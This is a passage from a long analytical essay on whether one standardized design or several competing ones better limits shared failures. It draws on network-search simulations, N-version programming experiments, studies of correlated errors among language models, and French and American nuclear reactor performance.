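The buyer in Nelson's example is a single authority, as were the US defence officials who backed five methods of producing material for an atomic bomb and continued four of them into production. According to Scherer, the apparent ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943, so an official who funded only the method that looked best at the time could easily have picked wrongly. A single owner can therefore maintain a variety of designs if it will pay for some it expects to discard. Nelson's buyer also has a reliable test at 20 months that separates good designs from poor ones.

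### How sharing can end a search too soon

*The Network Structure of Exploration and Exploitation* (Lazer and Friedman, 2007) simulates 100 agents who work on the same problem at once and can copy one another. A solution is a string of 20 ones and zeros, so there are about a million possibilities. Each digit's contribution to the solution's score depends on its own value and on five other digits, so one change can lower several contributions at once. This is an NK model with N = 20 and K = 5. It is a formal version of Alchian's mound of rocks, with many peaks where changing any one digit lowers the score.

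In each round, an agent copies the best solution among the agents it is linked to if that solution is better than its own. Otherwise it changes one digit of its own solution at random and keeps the change if the score improves. When every agent could see every other, scores rose fastest at first, but copies of an early leader's solution soon filled the population, and the search ended on a nearby peak. When the agents stood in a line and saw only their neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, so other agents kept improving different ones, and the population finished with better solutions. On an easy problem with only one peak, slow sharing had no such benefit.

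An operator who improves one design through small tested changes is doing the same kind of search. Suppose a car would drive better with a new camera and a new braking rule together, but worse with either alone. Tests of single changes would reject both. The operator could test pairs, but 20 components make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. A rival that had started with the new camera might have found the combination without looking for it.

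Lazer and Friedman's agents always know exactly how good a solution is. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) studies groups whose evidence is noisy. In its introductory example, four medical researchers put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. The two optimists try it. The new treatment is better, but both trials come out slightly against it, which has a 16% chance of happening. If all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to between 0.18 and 0.46, and they all go back to the old treatment. They learn nothing about the new treatment from using the old one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, she would still have put the probability at about 0.56 and tried the new treatment again.

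A single authority holding the average of the four opinions, just under 0.5, would not have tried the new treatment even once.

In the full simulation, each researcher starts with a random opinion, uses the treatment that seems better, and updates by Bayes' rule on her own results and those of the colleagues she is linked to. A run ends when everyone has returned to the old treatment, or when everyone is at least 99.99% sure that the new one is better. Zollman ran each network 10,000 times, and the new treatment was in fact better in every run. Researchers linked in a ring, each to two neighbours, reached the right answer more often than a group in which everyone saw everyone's results, but took much longer. Among all networks of six researchers, the five fastest had all or nearly all possible links, while four of the five most reliable would have split in two if they had lost any link. After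 disappointing results, about four times as many researchers changed treatment in a highly connected group as in a sparse one.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) repeated Zollman's simulations over a much wider range of settings and found that the advantage of sparse networks disappears in most of them. It remains only when there are few researchers, each batch of data is small, and the treatments are almost equally good. Zollman had reported that his ranking of the networks held when he changed the difference between the treatments. His treatments succeed with probability 0.5 and 0.501, so in 1,000 trials of each, the better one produces one extra success on average, while chance typically moves either count by about 16. When the difference is easier to detect, sharing less only slows the group down.

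This reply removes most of the general case against sharing, but the problem can remain for a fleet operator when a fault is rare. Suppose a repair halves the rate of the one-in-5-million-mile fault from the earlier calculation. In a one-week trial on 5% of the fleet, the expected count would fall from 0.02 events to 0.01. That difference is about a fourteenth of the typical chance variation, so it is about as hard to detect as Zollman's. Over a year of driving by the whole fleet, the expected counts would be about 21 and 10, a difference that is much easier to detect. An operator can therefore share everything at once and still avoid the problem, as long as it waits for enough data before it drops an option.

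A fleet operator can also avoid getting stuck on the worse version by reserving some cars for the one it currently favours less. The researchers in Zollman's model cannot do this, because they always use the treatment they currently believe is better and never test the other to learn more. The danger in the model comes from combining sharing with this short-sighted choice. Experiments with people have not consistently reproduced the benefit of slower sharing.

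### A better evaluator that everyone uses

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, found that uniformity can do harm even without a common breakdown or a search over time. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that both can use. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but if both firms use it, they share one ranking and its mistakes, whereas two recruiters make separate mistakes.

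They proved that, for a broad class of errors, there are levels of accuracy at which each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, yet both would do better if neither used it. When both use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second loses because it takes whoever the shared ranking put second, instead of getting a fresh opinion about the remaining candidates from its own recruiter.

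In a small example, three candidates are worth 2, 1 and 0. In one of the error models that Kleinberg and Raghavan used, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a constant factor below 1. With a factor of 0.5, a recruiter ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, while the algorithm, with a factor of 0.46, does so 60% of the time.

| Choice of the two firms | Average value of the person hired |
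|---|---|
| Both use recruiters | 1.241 each |
| One uses the algorithm | 1.277 with the algorithm, 1.229 with the recruiter |
| Both use the algorithm | 1.236 each |

Each firm gains by switching from a recruiter to the algorithm, but once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than before. Together the firms do best when one uses the algorithm and the other uses a recruiter, but the firm with the recruiter would then gain by switching too.

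The loss here is under half of one percent, and it disappears once the algorithm ranks the best candidate first about 61% of the time. The model also fits hiring better than repairs, because two firms cannot hire the same person, whereas every operator can install the same good repair. But the incentive applies to fleets too. A firm that replaces its own evaluation with a better shared one counts its gain in accuracy and ignores the independent judgment that the others lose. An industry can therefore move to one evaluator through a series of sensible decisions, without anyone asking whether it should have only one.

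### Harm that nobody counts

All of these models include a score that decision-makers can observe, if only with noise. An unrecognized error has no such score. Let the total harm from version i of a design be

Hᵢ = Mᵢ + Uᵢ

where M is the harm that the operator measures and U is the harm that it doesn't. Suppose M covers collisions and hard braking, and U is the delay to ambulances caught behind stopped cars. An update that makes the cars stop whenever they are uncertain lowers M and raises U. The operator will keep it and may go further in the next update.

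Rivals help because their U may differ. If one company's cars stop dead and another's pull over to the kerb, a city that records ambulance times can compare the streets where each company operates. If every car behaves the same way, the delay is easy to mistake for ordinary traffic. The city could compare ambulance times with those from before the cars arrived, but much else will have changed since then. Sah and Stiglitz make the related point that units doing similar work side by side can be rewarded for relative performance, which may be impossible in a hierarchy.

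Users can signal a problem without knowing what it is. Suppose a robotaxi company has 100,000 regular riders, and 2% of them leave in a normal month. An unpleasant driving habit that no log records as an error causes another 0.2% to leave. The company would lose 2,200 riders instead of 2,000, while chance usually moves the total by only about 44. The increase is clear, but a price rise or a wet month could also cause it. If a rival in the same city doesn't see a similar increase in departures, the weather is an unlikely explanation. A rival also gives dissatisfied riders somewhere to go, so they may leave over a smaller annoyance than if the alternative were owning a car.

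Both signals are incomplete. The patient in the delayed ambulance is usually not a customer of the taxi company, so cannot punish it by leaving. Rivals may also overlook the same problem, for example because a regulator judges all of them on collisions alone. Ten different designs tuned to that one measure could all delay ambulances, and comparing them would show nothing unusual. Variation's advantage in finding unrecognized errors depends on differences in what people measure and value, as well as differences in the machines.

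With a single authority, much depends on who chooses M. In *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz (1986) modeled appointments and found that the quality of managers varies more over time in a more centralized system. By the same reasoning, a perceptive head of safety might find a neglected harm for the whole fleet, and a poor successor might stop counting it everywhere.

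### Trials inside one fleet

The best answer to these arguments is that one operator can create variation itself. It can assign cars to different versions at random, which is rarely possible when comparing competing companies. It can keep testing a version after poor early results, avoiding the mistake Zollman's researchers made. It can also fund separate teams, as the Air Force funded separate prototypes, and share every result among them.

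A single operator can also arrange its reviewers as it likes. With the screeners from the earlier example, a majority vote of three would accept 78% of good repairs and 22% of bad ones, which is better than using two screeners in series or in parallel when the stakes are equal. Sah and Stiglitz observed in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) that an organization with enough reviewers, properly arranged, could in principle decide perfectly however fallible each of them was, as long as they did better than chance, but they named cost as the obstacle.

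It also matters whether reviewers' errors are independent, as it did for the monitors in the earlier calculation, because a single organization tends to give its reviewers the same tools. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured an extreme case. They had 28 language models approve or reject items such as factual claims and computer programs, and estimated how strongly the errors behind the votes were correlated. For repeated answers from one model, the median correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three answers was hardly better than a single answer. For openly available models from different families, it was about 0.6. In their simplest model of voting, if each voter is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.6, the majority is still wrong 14% of the time even with an unlimited number of voters. The figures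 come from screening tasks, not from designs on the road, but they show that an operator gains little by asking the same model again and that voters from different families are also far from independent.

Versions tested internally usually share more than their reviewers. They tend to have the same sensors, training data, simulator and most of the same code, so they can still have the same faults. The same management decides which ideas are worth testing. The scoring is also the same. If each version succeeds or fails on M, testing more versions won't reveal a difference in U, however large. Outside observers like the Austin school district can broaden what is scored, even without a second design.

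A company will find it harder to widen its own range of ideas. If it believes one version is more dangerous, it will struggle to justify keeping that version on public roads just to gather information, especially to its lawyers. The company may be wrong, as Zollman's researchers were. A rival that believes in that version doesn't have this problem and will keep collecting evidence about it.

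## Experiments on whether variation gives independent errors

Splitting a fleet among ten designs cuts the variance of losses tenfold only if the designs fail independently. Software engineers began testing the assumption of independence in the 1980s, when builders of critical systems already relied on it. In *N-version programming*, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. All the versions run at once, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a thousand cases and the failures are independent, any two versions fail together once in a million.

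Some systems used only two versions. The Airbus A310 ran two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long. In a similar system for railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Neither arrangement helps if both programs make the same mistake.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students each wrote a program to decide whether radar echoes come from a threat that justifies launching an interceptor missile. The program checks fifteen conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius, and produces 241 yes-or-no results. Nine of the students were at the University of Virginia and 18 at the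 University of California, Irvine, and all were told not to discuss the work.

Each program had to pass 200 random tests. It then ran on a million more, and the researchers compared its results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If failures had been independent, the individual failure rates would have produced about 126 cases with two or more failures. The difference is 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence.

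Using programs from two universities didn't help, because the common faults the researchers had analysed all occurred in programs from both. About half of all the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student handled only one of these possibilities. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and all 37 coincided with failures of the first program.

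The programs were short (327 to 1,004 lines), and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would represent about twenty years of use, so the test was much longer than any normal trial of such software.

### The dispute over the result

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped to invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that it had tested classroom programmers using a casual process, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own study, six teams each wrote a flight-control program in a different language. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

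In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence. Voting compares results, and different mistakes in unrelated parts of two programs can produce wrong results on the same difficult input. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ.

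The reply gives one side's account, but it cites a replication that is hard to dismiss. In a study led by NASA, four universities produced 20 versions of a program and tested them on 921,000 cases. The versions' failures were again not independent, and one of the critics, John Kelly, belonged to the research group. The argument continued for years, and Lyu, another of the critics, co-wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), which called fault correlation "a debatable topic".

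Using several versions can reduce failures even when their errors are far from independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated the gain from the 1986 data. On average, a single version failed on about 7 cases in 10,000, while a group of three voting by majority failed on about 4 in 100,000, a 19-fold reduction. If the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates, the reduction would have been more than 600-fold.

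Littlewood and colleagues were responding to Les Hatton, who had argued in 1997 that three ordinary versions with a vote would be more reliable than one excellent version developed with the same effort. His argument requires that the gain from voting not shrink as the versions improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst of the 27 programs one at a time, to imitate a better development process, the gain tended to grow. In the NASA data, however, the gain was generally smaller where the versions were more reliable, ranging from a 2-fold to a 64-fold reduction in failures across six combinations of simulated sensor failures. They concluded that nobody could assume several versions would be the better investment without measuring how the versions' failures depend on one another, which is difficult.

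### Programs written by AI agents

AI models have made it easier to produce many versions of a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification and 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 27 of those made no errors in a million cases. Two or more programs failed on the same case in 429 cases, compared with about 115 expected if their errors were independent.

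Most of the shared failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program must find the smallest circle that contains three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. For a long, flat triangle, that circle is much larger than necessary. The mistake appeared in all three languages and in programs by agents from competing companies. Ron and colleagues' counts of matching pairs imply that 16 of the 21 programs that failed on any input failed on exactly the same ones.

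Voting still helped. The average program failed 387 times, and the average group of three failed 131 times. About 68% of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs. The averages somewhat overstate the benefit of voting, because one very bad program accounts for more than half of the individual failures. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. An operator with a good test could have dropped that program and gotten much of the benefit without a vote.

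The earlier experiment covered only one specification. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used 224 programming problems, twelve models and five languages. They excluded problems that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed, as well as programs that could not pass three basic tests. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected by chance, given how often each program failed. On ordinary inputs, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. On edge cases, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 72%.

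A single program solved a problem completely 88% of the time, and a majority vote of five programs did so 91% of the time. That gain is 44% of what independent failures would have given. When all five programs came from the same model, the gain was only 24% of what independent failures would have given. Asking a model to be unconventional made almost no difference.

In absolute terms, though, the groups of five from one model did better than the mixed groups, at 94% compared with 91%. Strong models probably supplied more of the single-model groups, since more of their programs passed the basic tests. If so, adding weaker designs to a mixture can lower its quality by more than the diversity helps. The result supports the case for a central operator with one very good design, provided the operator can tell which design that is.

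### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models on three datasets. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Data | Models | Same wrong answer when both err | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm, a Stanford leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
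| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

In the third set, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and their departures from human ratings were also correlated. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same basic architecture. But more accurate models also had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy went with 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while having the same developer went with 2.2 points more. Choosing another supplier may therefore protect a buyer from shared errors less than the buyer might expect.

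Random choice is a lenient baseline, because a good multiple-choice question has at least one tempting wrong answer that would mislead independent test-takers too. Counts of shared errors also include some correct answers that were marked wrong because of mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on a benchmark of more than 12,000 questions and found 160 that every model missed. On seven of these, at least 36 models gave the same answer, and in some such cases the test was at fault.

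Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market with 20 firms, each of which interviews the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, though some of them may have been unsuitable. In another simulation, each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best applicants most reliably when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity.

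*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues at Stanford, 2023) examines whether people misjudged by one system would do better with another. Using 11 datasets of text, images and speech, the researchers counted the cases that every system available for a task got wrong. Such cases were common throughout. When a system improved, the benefit went mostly to people whom some other system already classified correctly, so competition raised average accuracy but did little for people whom every system failed.

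### How many independent systems three models are worth

The correlation between errors can be converted into an *effective number* of independent systems. Suppose k systems each make a numerical estimate, their errors have the same variance σ², and any two errors have correlation c. As with the monitors discussed earlier, the variance of the average error is σ²(c + (1 − c)/k). An average of n independent estimates has variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives

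n = k / (1 + (k − 1)c)

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three models from competing companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to estimate probabilities for 568 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. It was 0.78 after he removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

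Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2, independent models. Spiro gives about 1.3, but that is 1/0.77, the limit as the number of models with this correlation grows.

| Correlation between errors | 2 systems | 3 systems | 10 systems | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.77 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

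Spiro reports that correlations between human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, so ten people with a correlation of 0.2 would be worth more than any number of these models. All three models also gave "yes" too high a probability on average. Averaging cannot reduce this shared bias, and the formula leaves it out.

The correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how many faults the models share. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. If two models both give a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads, their errors will be identical whichever way it lands, although neither has made a mistake. Much of world affairs is similarly unpredictable, which raises the correlation between the errors of any competent forecasters.

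The formula also describes noise in an average, so it can't give the chance that every robotaxi in a city will stop at once. It does show that, at a correlation of 0.6, going from one system to two gives more than a third of the improvement that an unlimited number would. Li and Hai found a correlation close to that for committees of openly available models. An operator could get that much improvement by maintaining a second design, without a competitive industry.

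### What predicts shared failure

The evidence on whether better models fail more alike is mixed. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models tended to choose the same wrong answers. An accurate model gets the easy questions right, so its remaining errors are concentrated on misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key, where other accurate models will give the same answer. Nogueira and colleagues found that the stronger models in their coding study had more distinctive failures, but they measured whether two programs failed on the same test, and adjusted for how often each one failed. Neither result lets a buyer safely assume that two excellent models will be unusually alike or unusually different.

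In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a measurement that buyers could use to predict which models will fail together. They collected answers by 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the answers singly and in pairs. Compression software saves space by exploiting repetition, so two texts that compress much better together than separately have patterns in common. As a control, they also shuffled the bytes of each answer and compressed the results, to remove similarities that came only from using the same characters.

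They then tested the models on ten unrelated benchmarks. For each pair of models, they measured how often both gave the same wrong answer, adjusting for how strongly each question drew other models to the same mistake. Pairs whose answers shared fewer patterns tended to share fewer errors. The rank correlation between pattern difference and shared errors was −0.22, after allowing for accuracy and similarity in meaning. Excess agreement, where zero is the level expected by chance, averaged 0.167 among the most similar pairs and 0.086 among the most different.

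The relationship had the same direction on all ten benchmarks but was statistically clear on only four. It is too weak to show that any particular pair of models is safe to combine, but a buyer could use the measure to choose which pairs to test further. Even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would produce, so none of the 38 models was an obvious source of independent judgment.

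Systems that start out different can also become more alike by working together. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues studied groups of AI agents that discuss a task over several rounds (*Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). In the coding experiment, one agent wrote a program and others reviewed it for security, correctness, efficiency and readability. In the hiring experiment, four evaluators scored résumés, and in the peer-review experiment, three reviewers assessed conference submissions.

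In all three settings, the agents' scores converged, moved towards the ends of the scale and became slower to change. The coding groups produced fewer security vulnerabilities overall, but some kinds became more common. In the hiring experiment, the researchers instructed one evaluator to favour applicants according to stereotypes. The bias spread to the other evaluators and remained after the researchers removed the one that had introduced it.

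Mixing models from different families did not noticeably reduce these effects. An operator that uses several AI reviewers to check a repair should therefore record each verdict before the reviewers see one another's comments. Otherwise, the reviewers may agree only because they influenced one another.

### Groups that share less

Experiments with people have also tested Lazer and Friedman's finding that slower sharing leads to better solutions on difficult problems, with mixed results.

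Mason and Watts tested the claim in *Collaborative learning in networks* (2012), with 256 online experiments on groups of 16 people. The players searched a map for the best place to drill for oil, and each could see where a few others had drilled and what they had earned. The networks differed in how many players news of a good location had to pass through to reach everyone. Groups in which news spread quickly did better, even though the map had many minor peaks, which should have favoured slow communication.

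Derex and Boyd reached the opposite result in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016). Their participants mixed ingredients to develop a remedy for a virus and could build on earlier mixtures. When everyone could see everyone else's results, people copied the most successful member and soon worked on similar remedies. Partially connected groups kept a wider range of solutions, and some of these groups developed complex remedies that no fully connected group produced.

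The tasks explain much of the difference. On the oil map, a good location is useful as soon as somebody finds it. Other players can copy it and search nearby, and they lose little by abandoning their old drilling sites. In the remedy task, the best results came from combining the products of two separate lines of development. A fully connected group tended to drop one line as soon as the other moved ahead, which left it without both products to combine.

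Most repairs to a fleet resemble the oil map. If one team discovers that a certain sensor setting stops cars from braking for shadows, other teams gain by adopting it immediately. Developing a new kind of driving system is more like the remedy task, because an approach that performs worse today may supply a component that the leading approach needs later. A central operator can protect such an approach only by funding it while it is behind. The experiments used small groups for a short time, so they can't show how long a company would keep funding it.

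### What imperfectly independent designs still offer

Each robotaxi uses its own software to decide whether to brake, without a vote among cars, so the gains from majority voting do not carry over directly to a fleet. For a city with several robotaxi companies, the important figure is how many designs fail under the same condition.

The 1986 data are encouraging. The programs' failures were far from independent, but even in the worst of the million cases, 19 of the 27 programs worked. The programs by coding agents were less varied. Of the 48, 16 failed on the same set of inputs, though most of the others gave correct answers on those inputs. Since 27 of the 48 were flawless, an operator that had picked one of these would have done better than with either mixture. But it could not have identified one from the acceptance tests, because all 48 had passed them.

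Shared errors weaken the case for competition in another way, since a regulator who compares two companies' cars will not notice a fault that both have. They also make pooled incident reports more useful, because a fault in one company's cars is more likely to be in the others' too.

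## Statistical comparisons of concentrated and dispersed industries

Nuclear power allows a comparison of how whole industries learn over decades, which experiments with programs and small groups can't show. In France, one company, EDF, runs all the commercial reactors and built them in series of nearly identical units. In the United States, many separate utilities ordered reactors of several types, and for four decades most companies owned only one or two. Electricity is the same product whoever makes it, so reactor performance is fairly easy to measure.

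### French and American reactors

Lester and McCabe (1993), in *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power*, compared the operating performance of French and American light water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel. They found that reactors ran better as operators gained experience, and that the structure of the industry strongly influenced how much they improved. American plants suffered a "sizable operating performance penalty" because the industry used several types of light water reactor and because utilities were so fragmented that few sites had more than one reactor. French plants benefited from being very highly standardized and from having several reactors at a site.

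A simple model shows why design and siting would matter. A crew can learn from its own reactor, from the reactor next door and from reactors elsewhere, but a year of experience is probably worth less the further away it is. The useful experience behind one reactor is then

E = O + aS + bD + cX

where O is the reactor's own years of operation, S the years of other reactors on the site, D the years of reactors of the same design at other sites, and X the years of reactors of other designs. The weights a, b and c give the value of such a year compared with a year on the crew's own reactor.

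Suppose 48 reactors run for ten years, with equally common designs and invented weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01.

| Industry (illustrative) | Useful experience behind each reactor, in years |
|---|---|
| Six designs, one reactor per site | 21 |
| Six designs, four reactors per site | 33 |
| One design, one reactor per site | 57 |
| One design, four reactors per site | 69 |

The last industry gets more than three times as much useful experience as the first from the same 480 reactor-years. Three-quarters of the difference comes from the shared design and a quarter from the siting, although other weights would divide it differently. Economists can estimate the weights by observing how performance improves as each kind of experience accumulates, but only if reactors differ in how much of each kind they have. In a country with a single design, X is zero for every reactor, so economists can't use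 its records to estimate the value of experience with another design.

Ownership does not appear in the formula. Forty-eight companies could also reach 57 if they all bought the same design and told each other everything. A single owner can agree on a common design more easily and has more reason to put several reactors on one site. Single ownership may also raise b, because people share information more easily within a company than between companies.

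The comparison involves only two industries, however many reactors each has. France and the United States also differ in their regulators, workforces and demand for nuclear power, any of which could affect performance. According to *An assessment of the costs of the French nuclear PWR program 1970–2000*, nuclear plants supplied three-quarters of France's electricity, so operators had to turn reactors down when demand fell. This lowered their load factors (actual output as a share of the maximum), which probably makes French reactors look worse than they were in comparisons of output, though not in comparisons of the time they were ready to run.

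Standardization has a weaker record in construction. The same assessment found that the cost per kilowatt more than tripled between the first and last generations of EDF's French reactors. Escobar Rangel and a co-author found a smaller increase when they recalculated it with figures from the French Court of Auditors. They also found that larger reactors cost more, but that costs fell as builders repeated the same type.

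### Stress corrosion in a standardized fleet

In late 2021, inspectors found stress corrosion cracking near welds in some of EDF's reactors. It occurs when metal is under tension in a corrosive environment. *The Second Reactor*, a newsletter essay on nuclear power, traces the cracks to a geometry that EDF had adapted from the original design. EDF shut down other reactors to look for the same damage.

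The essay treats the episode as a cost of standardization, in which all fifty copies of a design share its flaw. That is too strong, since the essay also reports that only certain reactors had cracks. Standardization still had a cost, because EDF had to worry about every reactor with a similar geometry at the same time and could not send them a repair overnight. Somebody has to examine the metal in each reactor and replace it where necessary.

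An operator may also have to stop sound reactors because it can't tell which ones are sound. In a fleet where safety comes before output, a well-founded suspicion about a design can lead the operator to stop every copy, just as a common failure would. Waymo could respond to its flood problem by keeping cars off certain roads, but a nuclear operator that doubts a safety system may have no comparable way to keep the reactor in partial use.

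Because its reactors shared a design, EDF also knew where to look. If fifty companies had run fifty unrelated designs, a crack in one reactor would have given the others a reason to inspect their welds, but little idea of which to inspect first. The remaining differences within the French fleet may also have helped. When a fault appears in only some reactors, engineers can look for the cause in how those reactors differ from the rest, which they could not do in a perfectly uniform fleet.

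Whether the benefits of standardization outweigh an episode like this depends on how often such episodes occur. Suppose a common design keeps reactors running for an extra 3% of the time. Over 30 years, that adds 0.9 of a year's full output. A flaw that stopped a third of the fleet for a year would lose 0.33 of a year's output, so the common design would still produce more power overall even if this happened twice. However, the gain is spread over the 30 years, while the loss falls in a single year, when neighbouring countries may have little power to spare.

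Lester and McCabe published 28 years before inspectors found the cracks, so their comparison could not include the resulting stoppage. A longer record would only slowly reduce the uncertainty about how often such stoppages occur. If a fleet had one in 40 years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about one every seven years to one every 1,600 years.

### New owners for the same reactors

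The United States later provided a different comparison, because ownership of its reactors became more concentrated while their designs remained mixed. From the late 1990s, many states deregulated their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to companies that sold power in competitive wholesale markets. The three largest companies came to control more than a third of nuclear capacity, but the buyers did not replace the reactors with a standard model.

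*Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, a study of these sales, found that operating efficiency rose by 10%, mainly because reactors stopped less often and for shorter periods. If more concentrated ownership caused the gain, a company can improve its operations by running many reactors even when they are not alike. But deregulation and consolidation happened at the same time, and the 10% gain is their combined effect.

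More output might have come at the expense of safety, and some policymakers feared that it would. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested this with several measures of safety and a method called *difference-in-differences*. The method compares the change at the reactors that companies bought with the change at the reactors that stayed with their utilities:

effect = (sold after − sold before) − (unsold after − unsold before)

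Suppose emergency shutdowns fell from 1.0 to 0.4 a year at the sold reactors and from 0.9 to 0.5 at the others. The estimated effect of the sale would be the difference between the two declines, 0.6 minus 0.4, or 0.2 fewer shutdowns a year. This method removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a new federal rule. It assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the sales, which would be false if, for instance, the sold reactors had more room for improvement.

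Hausman found that safety improved and generation increased after the sales. Her article for general readers, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse* (2014), claims only that safety did not get worse and may have improved. That is enough to answer the policymakers' fear, but it is weaker support for the idea that larger owners find and repair more faults.

The main confounder is the financial incentive to keep reactors running. A company that sells power at the market price loses revenue whenever its reactor stops. At $30 per megawatt-hour, an idle 1,000-megawatt reactor loses $720,000 a day. A utility whose regulator lets it recover its costs from customers bears less of the loss. Managers in a competitive market therefore have a reason to prevent the incidents that stop a reactor, even if they run only one. To separate the effect of this incentive from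 that of consolidation, a researcher could compare reactors sold to companies that already ran many with reactors sold to companies that ran few.

The incentive also rewards managers only for preventing faults that interrupt production. A fault that leaves the reactor running, such as slow wear in a backup system that nobody has yet needed, costs the owner nothing until an inspector notices it.

### Separate owners who share incidents

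American owners learned from one another even before the sales. After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It collects incident reports from all the country's nuclear plants, analyses them and circulates the lessons. It also sends teams to evaluate how each plant is run. The institute pools observations without requiring plants to share a design or an owner. It can press its members to act, but the power to order a repair or close a plant belongs to the federal regulator.

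Competitors usually have reasons to hide their failures from one another, but nuclear operators have a stronger reason to share them, because a serious accident at one plant can bring new rules, longer inspections and public hostility for all the others. A robotaxi company faces some of the same pressure, since a city may restrict every driverless car after one company's crash. But the company may also gain riders when a rival gets into trouble, whereas a household can't refuse power from a particular reactor.

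The institute complicates the comparison with France, because American owners had been pooling incident reports for more than a decade by the time Lester and McCabe published. The penalty they found therefore can't be due only to owners keeping reports secret. At least part of it probably arises because a report about somebody else's reactor is hard to use when that reactor has different pumps, valves and procedures, which the formula represents as a low value of c.

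The institute's own effect is hard to measure. Every American operator belongs to it, so there are no outsiders to compare with the members. A comparison of the years before and after 1979 would also include the effects of the regulatory reforms that followed the accident.

### What airlines learned from their own accidents

*Learning from Complexity* (Haunschild and Sullivan, 2002) examined whether airlines learn more from past accidents and lesser incidents when the causes varied or when the same cause kept recurring. It covered 310 US airlines from 1983 to 1997, which had 1,346 accidents and incidents between them.

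They sorted the causes in federal investigators' reports into 23 categories, including pilot error, maintenance error, turbulence and birds. They then measured variety with an entropy index:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of causes in category i. If every cause falls into one category, H is 0. If four categories are equally common, it is 1.39. For each airline and year, they used the previous three years' events and gave older ones less weight.

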